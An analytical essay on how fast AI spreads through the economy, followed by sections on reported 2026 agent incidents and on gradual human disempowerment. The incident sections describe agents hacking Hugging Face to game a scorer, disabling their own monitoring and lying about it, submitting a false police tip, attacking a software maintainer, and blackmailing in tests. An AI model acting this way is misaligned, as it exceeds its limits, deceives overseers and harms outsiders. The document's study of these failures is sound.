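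In the 2023 survey by Grace, Stewart and colleagues, AI researchers' median forecast was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task, but 2116 for the full automation of labour. The 69-year gap probably reflects how people respond to the words "task" and "occupation" more than an expected delay between invention and use. Sarma and colleagues, who report these forecasts, explain that full automation requires economic deployment as well as capability, but respondents were told to think about whether machines could do each occupation, not whether employers would adopt them.

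### Who uses AI, and how much

The number of users has grown extremely fast. OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* put ChatGPT's weekly users at 1.2 billion in September 2026, about one person in seven, up from 100 million in 2023. Google's Gemini app passed a billion monthly users in October, up from 650 million a year earlier, according to PPC Land's *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn, Alphabet says*. The two figures aren't directly comparable, since monthly counts include less frequent users, and many people use both apps. By contrast, electricity took more than forty years from Edison's first power station to reach half of American homes.

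Narayanan and Kapoor reply that "deployment is not diffusion". A company can give hundreds of millions of people a new ability overnight, but how long they use it, and for what, matters more. Almost a year after OpenAI released models that reason at length before answering, fewer than 1% of ChatGPT's users chose one on a given day. GPT-5 then removed much of the obstacle to using them by choosing automatically when to reason. Within days, Sam Altman reported that daily use had risen to 7% among people with free accounts.

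"AI as Normal Technology" also dismissed a famous chart of ChatGPT reaching 100 million users in two months, arguing that it showed only curious early adopters. The paper noted that growth had then slowed, with only another 100 million users added in the following year. That criticism is much less convincing now that the number of users has grown sixfold. The paper's point about how intensively people use AI has held up better.

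Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, used language models to analyse arguments about AI in interviews from the Lex Fridman podcast. They found that guests on opposite sides of the debate about existential risk disagree mainly about what causes what and about the future, and rarely about current facts. The dispute over adoption fits this pattern, since both sides can quote the same user numbers but disagree about which numbers predict large effects.

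Hours of use are more informative than the number of users. In August 2024 the economists Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming surveyed a representative sample of Americans and found that about 40% of adults used generative AI. But people used it for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. If AI makes that work 25% more productive, overall productivity would rise by 0.125% to 0.875%. A year later, they found that the share of working hours had risen to 5.7%. With the same 25% gain, this would add about 1.4% to productivity in the less than three years since ChatGPT's release, or roughly half a percentage point a year, which is close to the rate in the example above.

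Time saved doesn't always become output, though. Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard linked survey answers from 25,000 Danish workers in eleven occupations to official records of their pay and hours. Workers who used chatbots reported saving about 3% of their time on average, but by the end of 2024 the records showed no significant change in their pay or hours. Some may have used the time to do better work, which wouldn't appear in these records.

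People can also be wrong about whether AI saves them any time. In a trial that METR published in July 2025, sixteen experienced programmers carried out 246 real tasks in open-source projects that they had worked on for about five years on average. METR randomly chose which tasks they could use AI for, and they took 19% longer on those tasks. They had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and after the trial they still believed it had cut it by 20%. The AI of early 2025 probably had little to add because the programmers were skilled and already knew the code well.

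METR repeated the experiment with newer tools and more programmers, and reported the results in February 2026. Programmers from the first trial took an estimated 18% less time with AI, with a margin of error from 38% less to 9% more. For new recruits, the estimate was only 4% less. METR thought the true gain was probably larger, because many programmers held back tasks that they didn't want to do without AI. Their reluctance made the experiment difficult to run, but it is also good evidence of adoption, because it shows that in about a year some of the people best able to work without AI had become unwilling to.

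### Productivity and missing jobs

According to the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, output per hour in American businesses outside farming was 2.1% higher in the third quarter of 2026 than a year earlier. This growth was at the low end of its range over the previous two years. Productivity grew by about 1.5% a year from 2007 to 2019, so the latest figure is consistent with AI adding the 0.6 percentage points in the worked example. But 2.1% is also roughly the average since 1947, so AI's contribution might be close to zero. The figure shows that AI isn't yet transforming the economy as a whole, but it is very weak evidence about whether AI will do so later.

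The job market may have changed more. Axios's *1m+ missing jobs* (November 2026) describes a report by the Burning Glass Institute, which studies the labour market, and RAISE US. They found that the United States has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than the pre-pandemic trend would predict. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. The shortfall comes mainly from employers hiring fewer people rather than from layoffs, and the report names AI as a possible cause.

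AI probably did not cause all of the fall in white-collar employment. The fall began only five months after ChatGPT appeared, when few employers could have reorganised their work around it. Interest rates had risen sharply by then, and technology companies had hired heavily during the pandemic. About 800,000 of the missing jobs also never existed. They count as missing only because the estimate assumes that white-collar employment would have kept growing as it did before the pandemic.

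If AI caused part of the gap, it has affected workers before having any clear effect on output. Not replacing people who leave is one of the easiest changes an employer can make, and it takes much less reorganisation than building a new kind of factory. AI could therefore affect graduates' job prospects quickly even if its spread looks slow in the productivity figures.

### AI in the hurricane forecast

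Sometimes AI becomes important without most people noticing. The US National Hurricane Center has used AI models since June 2025. AFP's *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (November 2026) reports that Google DeepMind's model's three-day forecasts are on average as good as earlier models' two-day forecasts, and that the center ranks the model among its best tools. In *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition* (September 2026), the hurricane specialist Michael Lowry found that up to 6 September DeepMind's model had predicted the paths of the season's storms better than the center's official forecasts, by up to 30% at five days.

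People on the coast still see a map and a warning from an official forecaster. This is much like what Stross expected, a machine that is superhuman at one task and has no reason to want anything.

It also took little more than a year, in a field where mistakes cost lives. Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI will spread slowly through such work. Hurricane forecasting seems to count against that prediction, though forecasters were unusually well placed to adopt AI. They already compared several computer models, so they could add another without changing how they worked. They also learn within days whether a forecast was right, and a person still decides what warning to issue. A hospital that wants AI to choose treatments has none of these advantages to the same degree.

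The final stage remains slow even here. An extra day of accurate warning saves lives only if officials use it, perhaps by sending buses to a nursing home on Tuesday instead of Wednesday. Even with better forecasts, road capacity and people's willingness to leave their homes still limit evacuations.

### What if the laboratories don't have to wait?

Two weeks before the essay appeared, Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and three co-authors published "AI 2027", a detailed scenario in which these delays would hardly matter. A fictional company, OpenBrain, automates programming early in 2027, then automates AI research, and has superintelligent AI by the end of the year. The rest of the economy has changed fairly little by then. The bottlenecks ease afterwards, when the US government, afraid of falling behind China, sets up special economic zones where AI can direct the building of robot factories.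 In one ending, the AI later kills nearly everyone. In the other, the United States slows AI development in time to prevent this, but a small group ends up with enormous power.

AI 2027 is named for a year that its authors considered plausible, though most of them expected events to take somewhat longer. They later judged that measurable progress in 2025 had run at about two thirds of the pace they had predicted. At the end of 2025, they published a new model in which programming would be fully automated several years later than in their original one. After further rapid progress, they moved their forecasts earlier again in spring 2026. They changed the dates but kept the mechanism, in which automated research comes first and the economy follows.

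Narayanan and Kapoor expected the world of 2027 to look "pretty much like the world in 2025". They argued that an AI system can't overcome external obstacles, such as drug trials, by improving its own design.

*Lab vs. Life*, a comparison of the two accounts, identifies the assumption on which this depends. In the essay's account, each round of AI progress has to wait until people have widely deployed the previous one, because AI needs real-world experience to keep improving. Alternatively, AI might improve a great deal inside a laboratory, on programming and research, and gain general skills that let it learn other kinds of work quickly. If so, the slow stages would still delay AI's economic effects but not the arrival of very capable AI.

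New firms could also shorten the delay. The owner of an old factory had to tear it down to get the full benefit of electricity, but anyone building a new one could start with the better layout. Similarly, a company that begins with AI agents has no old way of working to change. In software or advertising, such a company could take customers from established firms within a few years, although a new hospital would still need its licence.

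*AI is not normal technology* (2026) objects to the essay's reasoning. AI's impacts may well arrive gradually at first, but it doesn't follow that AI is continuous with past technologies or will keep spreading gradually. The objection is fair because earlier technologies, such as electricity, did not help design their successors, so we have no precedent for one that does.

Narayanan and Kapoor have conceded more about self-improvement than about anything else. In their 2025 guide they wrote that their thesis would hold even if AI began to improve itself, though they accepted in a footnote that they were more likely to be wrong in that case. In his lecture *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) describes the framework as correct "unless and until" there is a discontinuity, such as one from self-improvement. He still maintains that no laboratory milestone will suddenly put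 everyone out of work. But the exception is large, because people who forecast a hard take-off expect this kind of discontinuity.

*The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) is the latest restatement of this view, and it announces a research group called STABL. The first item on the group's research agenda is how to measure progress towards self-improvement. The paper also puts more weight on reform than earlier versions did. For example, Kapoor and colleagues want to find out how to make clinical trials faster, while many people only point out that trials will delay new drugs however well AI designs them. If reforms like this succeed, AI will spread more quickly, so the long delays they predict are partly a result of institutions they hope to change.

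The evidence conflicts on how close the exception is. *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) reports that METR attributes about 80% of the recent acceleration at Anthropic to AI assistance, with substantial uncertainty. Salvaggio also notes that Anthropic was about to go public at a hoped-for valuation of $1.4 trillion. Narayanan agrees that AI is changing programming and AI research before other kinds of work. So laboratories can transform how they work with little change in national statistics.

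AI agents haven't automated all of research, however. STABL's founders asked leading agents to carry out open-ended AI research and write it up, and expert reviewers firmly rejected the papers. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which agents tried to match a training technique from a recent paper that the models had not seen. The best attempt achieved 15% of the technique's gains, after experiments that used thousands of dollars' worth of computing. This is an early result from a single technique, but it is hard to reconcile with the idea that the people in these laboratories will soon be unnecessary.

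### The remaining dangers, and what would refute the view

If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, a sudden loss of control is unlikely, but institutions can still fall behind. Slow change helps only when people can tell what is causing the damage, as their comparison of self-driving cars with social media shows. When a self-driving car hits someone, everyone can see which company's software was driving. Cruise lost its licence after an accident and later closed its robotaxi business, while Waymo, which had been more careful, took the lead. Social media companies had many years to make their recommendation algorithms safer, and regulators had as long to make them do it. But it is very hard to prove that a feed made a particular teenager ill, and researchers still disagree about how much harm the feeds do.

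Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to worsen existing problems, including inequality, mass surveillance and the concentration of power. The Industrial Revolution was a normal technological change in their sense, and it brought decades of harsh working conditions. Their essay leaves out military AI because much of it is secret and follows different rules. This is a serious gap for anyone worried about a seizure of power. An army can adopt a new system without waiting for customers, insurers or a licence, and it has a strong reason to hurry if it thinks a rival is doing the same.

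The view is difficult to test, partly because its supporters and "AI 2027" both predicted an ordinary-looking economy in 2026. But some future observations would count heavily against it. Productivity growth above 5% a year for several years, beginning before 2030, would be far too fast for a process that is supposed to take decades, as would a rise in AI's share of working hours from about 6% to more than half in two or three years. The view would also be much less plausible if hospitals and courts began to let AI make important decisions alone soon after it became capable of making them, or if AI clearly outperformed the best human teams at forecasting elections.

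Sarma and colleagues suggest that another sign would be AI that can complete software projects lasting several weeks on its own. Claude's rewrite of Bun came close, but an engineer supervised the work and Claude had an old program to copy. Even a fully independent success would mainly be evidence that methods and products had advanced, which Narayanan and Kapoor already allow for.

The most direct refutation would be an AI system that gained a lot of money, computing power or political influence without people gradually coming to trust it with them. That would show that AI can gain power without diffusing slowly first. Finding out this way would be dangerous, because the time that slow diffusion was supposed to provide might already be gone.

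## Do serving systems stay within their instructions? The agent incidents of 2026

Slow adoption gives people time to react only if AI systems stay within the limits people set. Several systems broke those limits in the summer of 2026, and these incidents are the best test so far of Stross's claim that a machine built around its user's needs might do harm by accident but not on purpose.

An agent that breaks its instructions may be wrong about its situation, for example by mistaking a real website for part of a test. It may be overzealous and do what its user asked by means the user would have forbidden. Or it may be working towards a goal that its designers never intended, which it picked up in training or from other agents. Only the first is clearly an accident in Stross's sense. To tell the three apart, it helps to ask whether the agent knew it was out of bounds and whether its actions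 served the task as the user had set it.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July, OpenAI tested its models' hacking skills on ExploitGym, a set of tasks in which an agent has to break into a program through a specific flaw and bring back a hidden piece of text, called a flag, as proof. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents without some of the safeguards it uses for its customers. Nearly all the agents were supposed to work alone and without internet access.

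Many of the tasks were impossible. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) cites an estimate from ExploitGym that the intended flaw offers no way into 30–40% of the programs. On 8 July, an agent that had concluded its task was impossible found a way to leave a request for help where other agents could read it. Within a few hours, more than 50 agents were posting messages. About 1,200 agents eventually exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files.

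About 700 of these agents then attacked Hugging Face, a company that runs a platform for sharing AI models and data. They got into its servers on 11 July and obtained some private data before the company shut them out on 13 July. More than 90% of agents joined the attack if they had been on the message board for at least four hours when it began.

By then, the agents already had the answers they needed. They had worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task within hours of setting up the board. But they had also read the paper describing ExploitGym, which led them to believe that an automated scorer would check whether they had used the intended flaw. They therefore tried to find a way to fool the scorer, and hoped that Hugging Face's data would show them how it worked. Of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour, 97 were interested in the scorer, 89 were looking for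 solutions or other agents' attempts, and 21 wanted to help their peers. ("Wanted" is shorthand here for what the agents wrote in their reasoning. An AI model sorted the reasons, and METR had little time to check its work.)

OpenAI's version of the test didn't include the check. The agents could have received full marks by handing in their flags days earlier, so the break-in gained them nothing.

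Their mistake about the scorer explains why they went to Hugging Face, but not why they were willing to attack it. In the transcripts that METR sampled, agents often wrote that their actions were outside their task. One acknowledged this, then wrote: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." A few refused to take part. One agent blocked another's plan to email a researcher for access to data because it considered this manipulation, and the other agent obeyed. But no agent alerted a human, and METR found at most six that considered it.

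Excess zeal for the assigned task doesn't explain the behaviour well either. The instructions ruled out every route except the intended flaw, and the agents faked that route to pass without doing the task. Their goal was a passing score, which training can easily instil even if nobody chooses it. When an agent can score highly without doing the job well, reinforcement learning can strengthen its pursuit of the score. Researchers call the resulting behaviour reward hacking.

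METR (2025) had already found that models cheated even when they knew it went against users' intentions. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that elaborate cheating became more common during a training run that contributed to the main model in the break-in, and that the training then reinforced it.

The agents also took up goals from one another. One hesitated to run code on Hugging Face's systems because its instructions didn't cover them. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the hesitant agent treated this as authorisation. Some agents ended their own runs early, which probably meant failing their tasks, so that the group could learn how the scorer reacted. OpenAI believes that training agents to work in teams taught them to cooperate even where nobody had asked them to. These agents gave up their own tasks to help a group that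 was breaking into a company, which makes the idea that a machine may lack self-interest less reassuring than Stross found it.

A goal picked up in this way need not be a lasting one. Of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, 198 (22%) had never been solved by any OpenAI model before the incident, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board, so the trouble came mainly from agents that were stuck. OpenAI also found that a model could be more than a hundred times less likely to attack the surrounding computers when it ran with ChatGPT's usual instructions and software. That is good news for ChatGPT's users, but it means that a model's good behaviour in one setting is weak evidence of how it will behave in another.

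METR's investigation has serious limits. OpenAI chose the dates and the questions, and could remove non-public information from the report. Agents had been leaving each other messages since May, and by 19 July they had administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters, but METR covered neither period in depth. METR couldn't query the internal model behind about 95% of the activity. It also had to rely on GPT-5.6 Sol to read most of the transcripts, although that model had taken part in the attack and sometimes described malicious actions too charitably. METR found that agents often tried to fool automated checks but rarely tried to deceive people. That finding is encouraging, but it depends partly on GPT-5.6 Sol's reading of the transcripts.

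### Claude on real websites

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) describes smaller incidents on real websites, some belonging to American government agencies. Claude submitted sensitive forms, ran commands on a server and got round restrictions on data that normally required a token or a fee. Anthropic judged the real-world effects minimal, but switched off live internet access for all its internal evaluations while it checked its monitoring.

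In the best-known case, Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, was inventing and carrying out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. On 18 July it reached a page with a police tip form about an unsolved murder in Philadelphia. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), the model's instructions forbade it to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but did not rule out submitting forms. The model wrote that it recalled seeing someone "matching the description" in the area at the time, although the page contained no description.

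Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved homicide* (2026) reports that the tip went to spam and never reached an investigator. The police learned of it only when Anthropic told them in October. The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026) reports that the police criticised the company for taking two months to tell them.

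The best explanation for this case is a simple mistake. Sending a tip is an obvious example task for a page with a tip form, and there is no sign of an attempt to mislead the police for some further purpose. The model apparently did not account for the fact that the form led to real people with a real case, and neither had the people who wrote its instructions.

Most of the other behaviours were forms of what Anthropic calls persistence, in which Claude, unable to complete a task, works around a restriction instead of stopping. This is excess zeal in the ordinary sense. An agent that gets past a paywall to fetch figures someone asked for is still working for that person, but against the interests of whoever owns the data.

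Anthropic had also found four more serious cases, in which Claude gained access to outsiders' systems during hacking tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that Claude's instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a faulty set-up had connected Claude to the real internet. The company searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as severe. In one of the four, according to SecurityWeek, the model treated the systems it attacked as part of the exercise in 87% of its reasoning, and raised the possibility that they belonged to someone else in only 1%. It repeatedly tried to abandon the task once it realised it couldn't reach its target. This looks like a genuine mistake caused by the testers.

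In 9 of 43 runs of a hacking test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, Claude Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). It submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The institute had deliberately left internet access on, so a setup mistake can't explain the model's actions. The institute says no harm resulted.

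The institute then ran an experiment that can distinguish between the readings. In *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (UK AI Security Institute, October 2026), researchers replayed the scenario and told the model that its target was a real person with no connection to the test. The model attacked no less often. When researchers asked it separately about such an attack, it often said that attacking would be harmful.

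The model may have been overzealous, since it was still trying to retrieve the data the testers had asked for. But an unintended goal of succeeding by any means would explain the results equally well, and the replays don't show which explanation is right. The maintainer would have had the same problem either way. Like the imagined machine that breaks into a hospital's records for its owner, the model gave little weight to anyone outside its task. Newer Claude models attacked less often in the replays, but they also remarked more often that they seemed to be in a test, so it is hard to tell how much they have improved.

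AI companies can describe this behaviour better than they can explain it. On 20 October, OpenAI disclosed two recent cases in which agents had taken routine instructions as permission to weaken its safety monitoring. One of the agents then falsely denied it. ABC News's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) reports that OpenAI suggested "benign" over-persistence as a possible cause but admitted it had no satisfying explanation. According to The Decoder, METR has called for independent researchers to investigate, or at least review, the most serious incidents and to ask what motives lay behind them and how those motives arose. OpenAI did not include those questions in the Hugging Face investigation.

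### Training a system to serve

Language models may pick up human motives from the writing they learn from, whereas Stross expected a machine to lack them unless somebody built them in. In earlier tests with invented scenarios, Claude had threatened people with blackmail. Anthropic came to believe that the original source was online text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation, according to Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says*. If so, a machine that never evolved can act out a survival instinct because it has read so many stories about machines that have one. Anthropic says its newer models no longer show this behaviour.

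Companies can train some of these faults away, but training on the fault itself may not improve behaviour in other situations. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov and colleagues, May 2026) describes experiments on older Claude models. Training a model directly on cases like those in a test of fictional dilemmas improved its score on that test, but not its results in separate audits. Training a model to advise people on their own ethical dilemmas worked much better, and cut its misbehaviour on the same test to about zero, even though giving advice is very different from facing the dilemma oneself. Training on stories about AIs behaving well also helped, as did training on documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why.

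These results suggest that reasons carry over to new situations better than examples do, but they don't show that reasons are enough. Mythos 5 could often explain why an attack would be harmful, but this knowledge did not reliably stop it. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026), Jack Lindsey, who studies the inner workings of models at Anthropic, writes that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

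OpenAI has responded to the Hugging Face incident by rewarding agents when they recognise that a task is broken and ask for help or stop. This addresses the immediate trigger, because agents stuck on an impossible task had no way to succeed honestly. OpenAI is also training agents to distrust instructions from other agents that lack authority over them. But if Lindsey is right, an agent might learn to stop when a hacking test is broken and still refuse to give up when it can't find a cheap flight.

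Controls outside the model don't depend on its motives in the same way. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a program that monitors for attempts to escape a test or use the internet unexpectedly, blocks them before they run and alerts a person. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face. The company had such monitors in July but had not turned them on for these tests.

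How often agents cheat depends heavily on the model. The security startup Gray Swan published results from 25 test scenarios in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* (December 2026):

| Model | Company | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

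Two models from the same company differ almost eightfold in how often they cheat, so the higher rates are clearly avoidable. The lowest rate may understate how often the model cheats at work. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol: The System Card* (Mowshowitz, November 2026) quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of knowing when it was in an evaluation, and a model that recognises tests may behave better in them.

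Even a low rate of cheating may rise once agents work together. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI Agent Swarms* (Sumer Vaid, November 2026) reports 17 experiments with six leading models and about 20,000 agents. Vaid registered the plans in advance, which makes it harder to report only the striking results. Among agents that rarely cheated alone, 94% cheated after they saw a teammate's cheat accepted. Seeing the cheat rejected instead did little to reduce cheating, and agents went on to cheat on new tasks. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

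If each agent has an independent 0.8% chance of cheating, there is about an 87% chance that at least one in a group of 256 will cheat. Its neighbours may then copy it. Combining these results is only illustrative, because Gray Swan and Vaid used different tasks. But it matches what happened on OpenAI's message board, where one agent's reason for continuing was that its peers were doing it. A company that tests agents one at a time could therefore badly underestimate how likely a team of them is to cheat.

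### When a tool obeys the wrong person

An AI tool with no zeal, mistaken belief or goal of its own can also do harm if someone hijacks it. In late October, hackers stole about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. The FBI blamed North Korea, according to The Record's *FBI blames N. Korea's TraderTraitor for Binance theft* (November 2026). According to Futurism's account of Binance's investigation, the months of preparation included sham job interviews and the hijacking of an AI tool.

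The AI tool belonged to Binance. Security executive Ori Segal argued in The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* (November 2026) that this was the only new element and that no other step needed AI. The case is therefore weak evidence that AI makes thieves more capable, but better evidence that when a company gives an AI tool access to its systems, anyone who gains control of the tool gets that access too.

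Stross's argument doesn't cover the possibility that someone other than the owner takes control. Unlike a hand, which only its own body controls, software follows instructions from anyone who can give them. Schroeder's machine would be no safer if a thief could become its user, because it would care about the thief's needs as fully as it had cared about the owner's. Built-in limits would help here too, but the tool also needs a reliable way to verify who is instructing it.

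### What survives of Stross's safety claim

Stross was right that customers and companies would not want rebellious machines. OpenAI locked away the model that had led the attack on Hugging Face, and delayed other training while it improved its security. There is also no known evidence that the agents hated people or wanted to be free of them. Much of their behaviour was helpful, but it helped the wrong parties and harmed others.

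The premise that a machine will have only the motives its makers want is false, because companies choose the tasks, the training text and the rewards, but not exactly what a model learns from them. A model without malice can also still do harm that isn't accidental. Many of the agents at Hugging Face recognised that they were exceeding their instructions, and Mythos 5 attacked even when researchers told it that its target was a real outsider. The most worrying incidents of 2026 were neither accidents nor deliberate betrayals, the only two possibilities Stross allowed for.

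His exception for people with "self-destructive impulses" was also too narrow, because ordinary carelessness was enough. An OpenAI team noticed an agent using a message board in late May, but the people who handled a related outage in early July didn't understand its significance and let the tests resume. California sued OpenAI on 16 November, alleging that inadequate safeguards had made the attack foreseeable (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*, 2026).

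None of these harms required an intelligence explosion. The main model at Hugging Face was similar in scale to one already publicly released, the false murder tip came from a small model, and the tool at Binance only needed access. The agents at OpenAI probably achieved more together than any of them could have alone, but they did so by sharing work, without redesigning themselves.

If AI's abilities rose faster, the same faults would be more dangerous, but people were already too slow to catch them. The agents went from their first request for help to running code on Hugging Face's servers in less than three days. OpenAI's security alert came eight days later.

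## Losing influence step by step: danger without a take-off

The agents in the incidents of 2026 overstepped their instructions, and somebody eventually noticed. People could also lose influence to AI systems that do exactly what their users ask. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) describes how this might happen without a jump in AI ability, a plot by machines or a coup.

They begin by explaining why economies, states and cultures serve people as well as they do. One reason is that people deliberately control them by voting, striking, boycotting companies and passing laws. The other is that none of these systems has ever been able to run without people. Someone in a rich city can buy coffee every morning because farmers, drivers and baristas want wages, and because the customer has earned wages too. Consumer spending makes up around 70% of American output, so companies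 mostly make things that people with an income want to buy.

States need people as taxpayers, soldiers and officials. Even a dictator needs guards, who can refuse an order. Kulveit and colleagues cite historical research suggesting that governments extended schooling and political rights partly because they needed skilled workers and motivated armies.

Culture has depended on people in a similar way. A belief that ruined everyone who held it tended to disappear with their communities. AI could remove that limit by producing and spreading ideas whether or not they help anyone. A mostly harmless early case is "Sydney", an emotionally volatile character that appeared in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. Users posted their conversations with Sydney online, newspapers wrote about them, and the text ended up in training data. Models from other companies could then adopt the same character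 after a few lines of prompting.

As AI takes over the work, deliberate control also weakens. A strike achieves little if the employer can replace the strikers overnight. Even managers who dislike the trend may join it to keep up with their rivals.

In the milder of two outcomes that Kulveit and colleagues describe, people get richer but have less and less say in decisions. They compare this to the position of many Indigenous peoples in North America, whose artists have better tools and larger audiences than ever but whose cultures have little influence in the countries around them. In the more severe outcome, AI-run businesses outbid people for land and energy until many can't afford necessities.

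### From wages to political weight

A made-up country shows how a loss of influence could spread from the economy to the state. Its government taxes wages at 30% and all other income at 20%. AI then doubles the country's income, while workers' share of it falls from 60% to 15%.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| National income | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| Workers' pay | 600 | 300 |
| Tax on pay | 180 | 90 |
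| Tax on other income | 80 | 340 |
| Share of tax that comes from pay | 69% | 21% |

The country can easily afford to look after its workers. If the government gave all of its extra revenue to them and raised the tax on other income from 20% to about 22%, they would have as much to spend as before.

Workers' bargaining position is much worse, though. Before the change, a tenth of workers could cost the government about 7% of its revenue by staying at home, but afterwards only 2%. The owners of a tenth of the country's capital could put 3% of revenue at risk before the change by threatening to move abroad, and 8% afterwards. A minister choosing between a retraining scheme for workers and a data centre for owners now has a stronger financial reason to pick the data centre. The data centre then automates more jobs, which makes the financial reason to favour owners slightly stronger the next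 time.

The payments that make up for lost wages also create a problem, because workers come to depend on the government for money when it no longer depends on them for taxes. Kulveit and colleagues call this shifting the burden. Using the state to fix the economy makes everything depend on the state staying responsive to people, just as it loses some of its reasons to respond to them.

Their real-world comparison is with rentier states, which live mainly on income such as oil revenue and so need less from their citizens. *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) uses the same comparison to argue for taxing AI use early, while governments still have a reason to care what citizens want. It claims that most people in Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty, which is plainly wrong for Saudi Arabia and Oman. Saudi Arabia is a better example of the milder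 outcome, in which many citizens live comfortably but have little say. Norway also has a great deal of oil money, yet it is one of the world's most democratic countries. It was already a democracy when it found oil, which suggests that good rules can survive a large new income if they are in place first.

Voting could also preserve people's political influence. Pensioners pay little tax on wages, but politicians court them because they turn out to vote. This is a good reason to doubt that political influence simply follows tax payments. But elections rely on officials who count votes honestly and on police and soldiers who won't help a loser stay in office. If AI does those jobs too, fewer people will be in a position to uphold the result.

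### Slow machines made of people

The fear that people will end up serving systems they built is much older than language models. *The Singularity in Our Past Light-Cone* (2010), a short essay by the statistician Cosma Shalizi, argues that the Singularity was the industrial revolution and was over by the end of 1918. Technology changed in ways nobody could forecast, and life changed with it. Markets and bureaucracies grew into vast information-processing systems that drew in more and more of the world. Shalizi wrote that these systems are not intelligent "yet ceaselessly calculating", and that they treat even the people who run them as disposable.

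On this reading, history is partly reassuring, because people lived through a Singularity and in many countries won the vote and better pay during it. But they won these from employers and governments that needed millions of clerks, miners and soldiers. The worry about AI is that employers and governments may not need people in this way the next time they bargain.

In a talk to a hackers' congress in December 2017, Stross called corporations "very old, very slow AIs". Every company needs revenue to survive, so companies with very different aims all pursue money. This is an example of instrumental convergence that doesn't involve a machine mind. A company can also replace anyone who works for it, including its chief executive.

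Stross's main example was the car. Car companies benefit from cheap fuel, wide roads and spread-out suburbs, and the industries around them lobby for laws that provide them. Britain closed many railway branch lines in the 1960s under a transport minister, Ernest Marples, who made a fortune from shares in a motorway builder. Road accidents kill about 1.25 million people a year worldwide.

Those deaths are a counterexample to Stross's 2011 claim about self-destructive impulses. Cars have no motives, and hardly anyone involved wants to die or to kill. People want to get to work, earn a salary or collect a dividend, and the harm comes from millions of them doing so at once under rules the industry helped to write. Stross did not withdraw the earlier claim and still saw little sign of self-directed AI, but in the talk located the danger in the organisation that owns the machine rather than in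 the machine's motives.

Regulation is the usual remedy, and it made cars far safer by bringing in seat belts, crumple zones and brakes on all four wheels. But it sometimes fails, because regulators often come from the industries they oversee and rules can arrive too late. The European Union's rule on cookie notices appeared in 2011, but Stross thought it would have been useful in 1993. Tim Berners-Lee, who invented the web, had estimated that it went through five years of change every year, so the 18-year delay was equivalent to ninety years.

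In *What failure looks like* (2019), Paul Christiano described how AI could strengthen these pressures. Trial and error works well for goals that are easy to measure. A campaign can test a thousand messages to find which ones persuade Bob to vote for Alice, but it can't test whether voting for Alice would bring about the society Bob wants. Police can reduce reported crime by preventing crimes or by discouraging people from reporting them. As AI gets better at hitting targets, the gap between the target and the real aim grows. People correct the measures for a while, but eventually the system becomes so complex that they need AI to correct it, and that AI has measurable targets too.

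Christiano also feared that training would produce systems that seek influence, since behaving well is a good way to gain influence. They would be useful for years and then fail together in a crisis. In both stories, people have not solved alignment, so neither shows that obedient machines would be dangerous. One reader added that the gentle tone could mislead, because AI systems may take what they want by force if they control the armies by then.

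Andrew Critch, an AI researcher, put more of the blame on competition in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021). In Critch's story, companies buy software that does their managers' jobs. The most automated firms make deals faster and begin to trade mainly with one another. They sell people so many cheap goods that nobody can prove harm in court. By the time people agree that something is wrong, they depend on these firms too much to stop them, and the firms use up farmland and drinking water.

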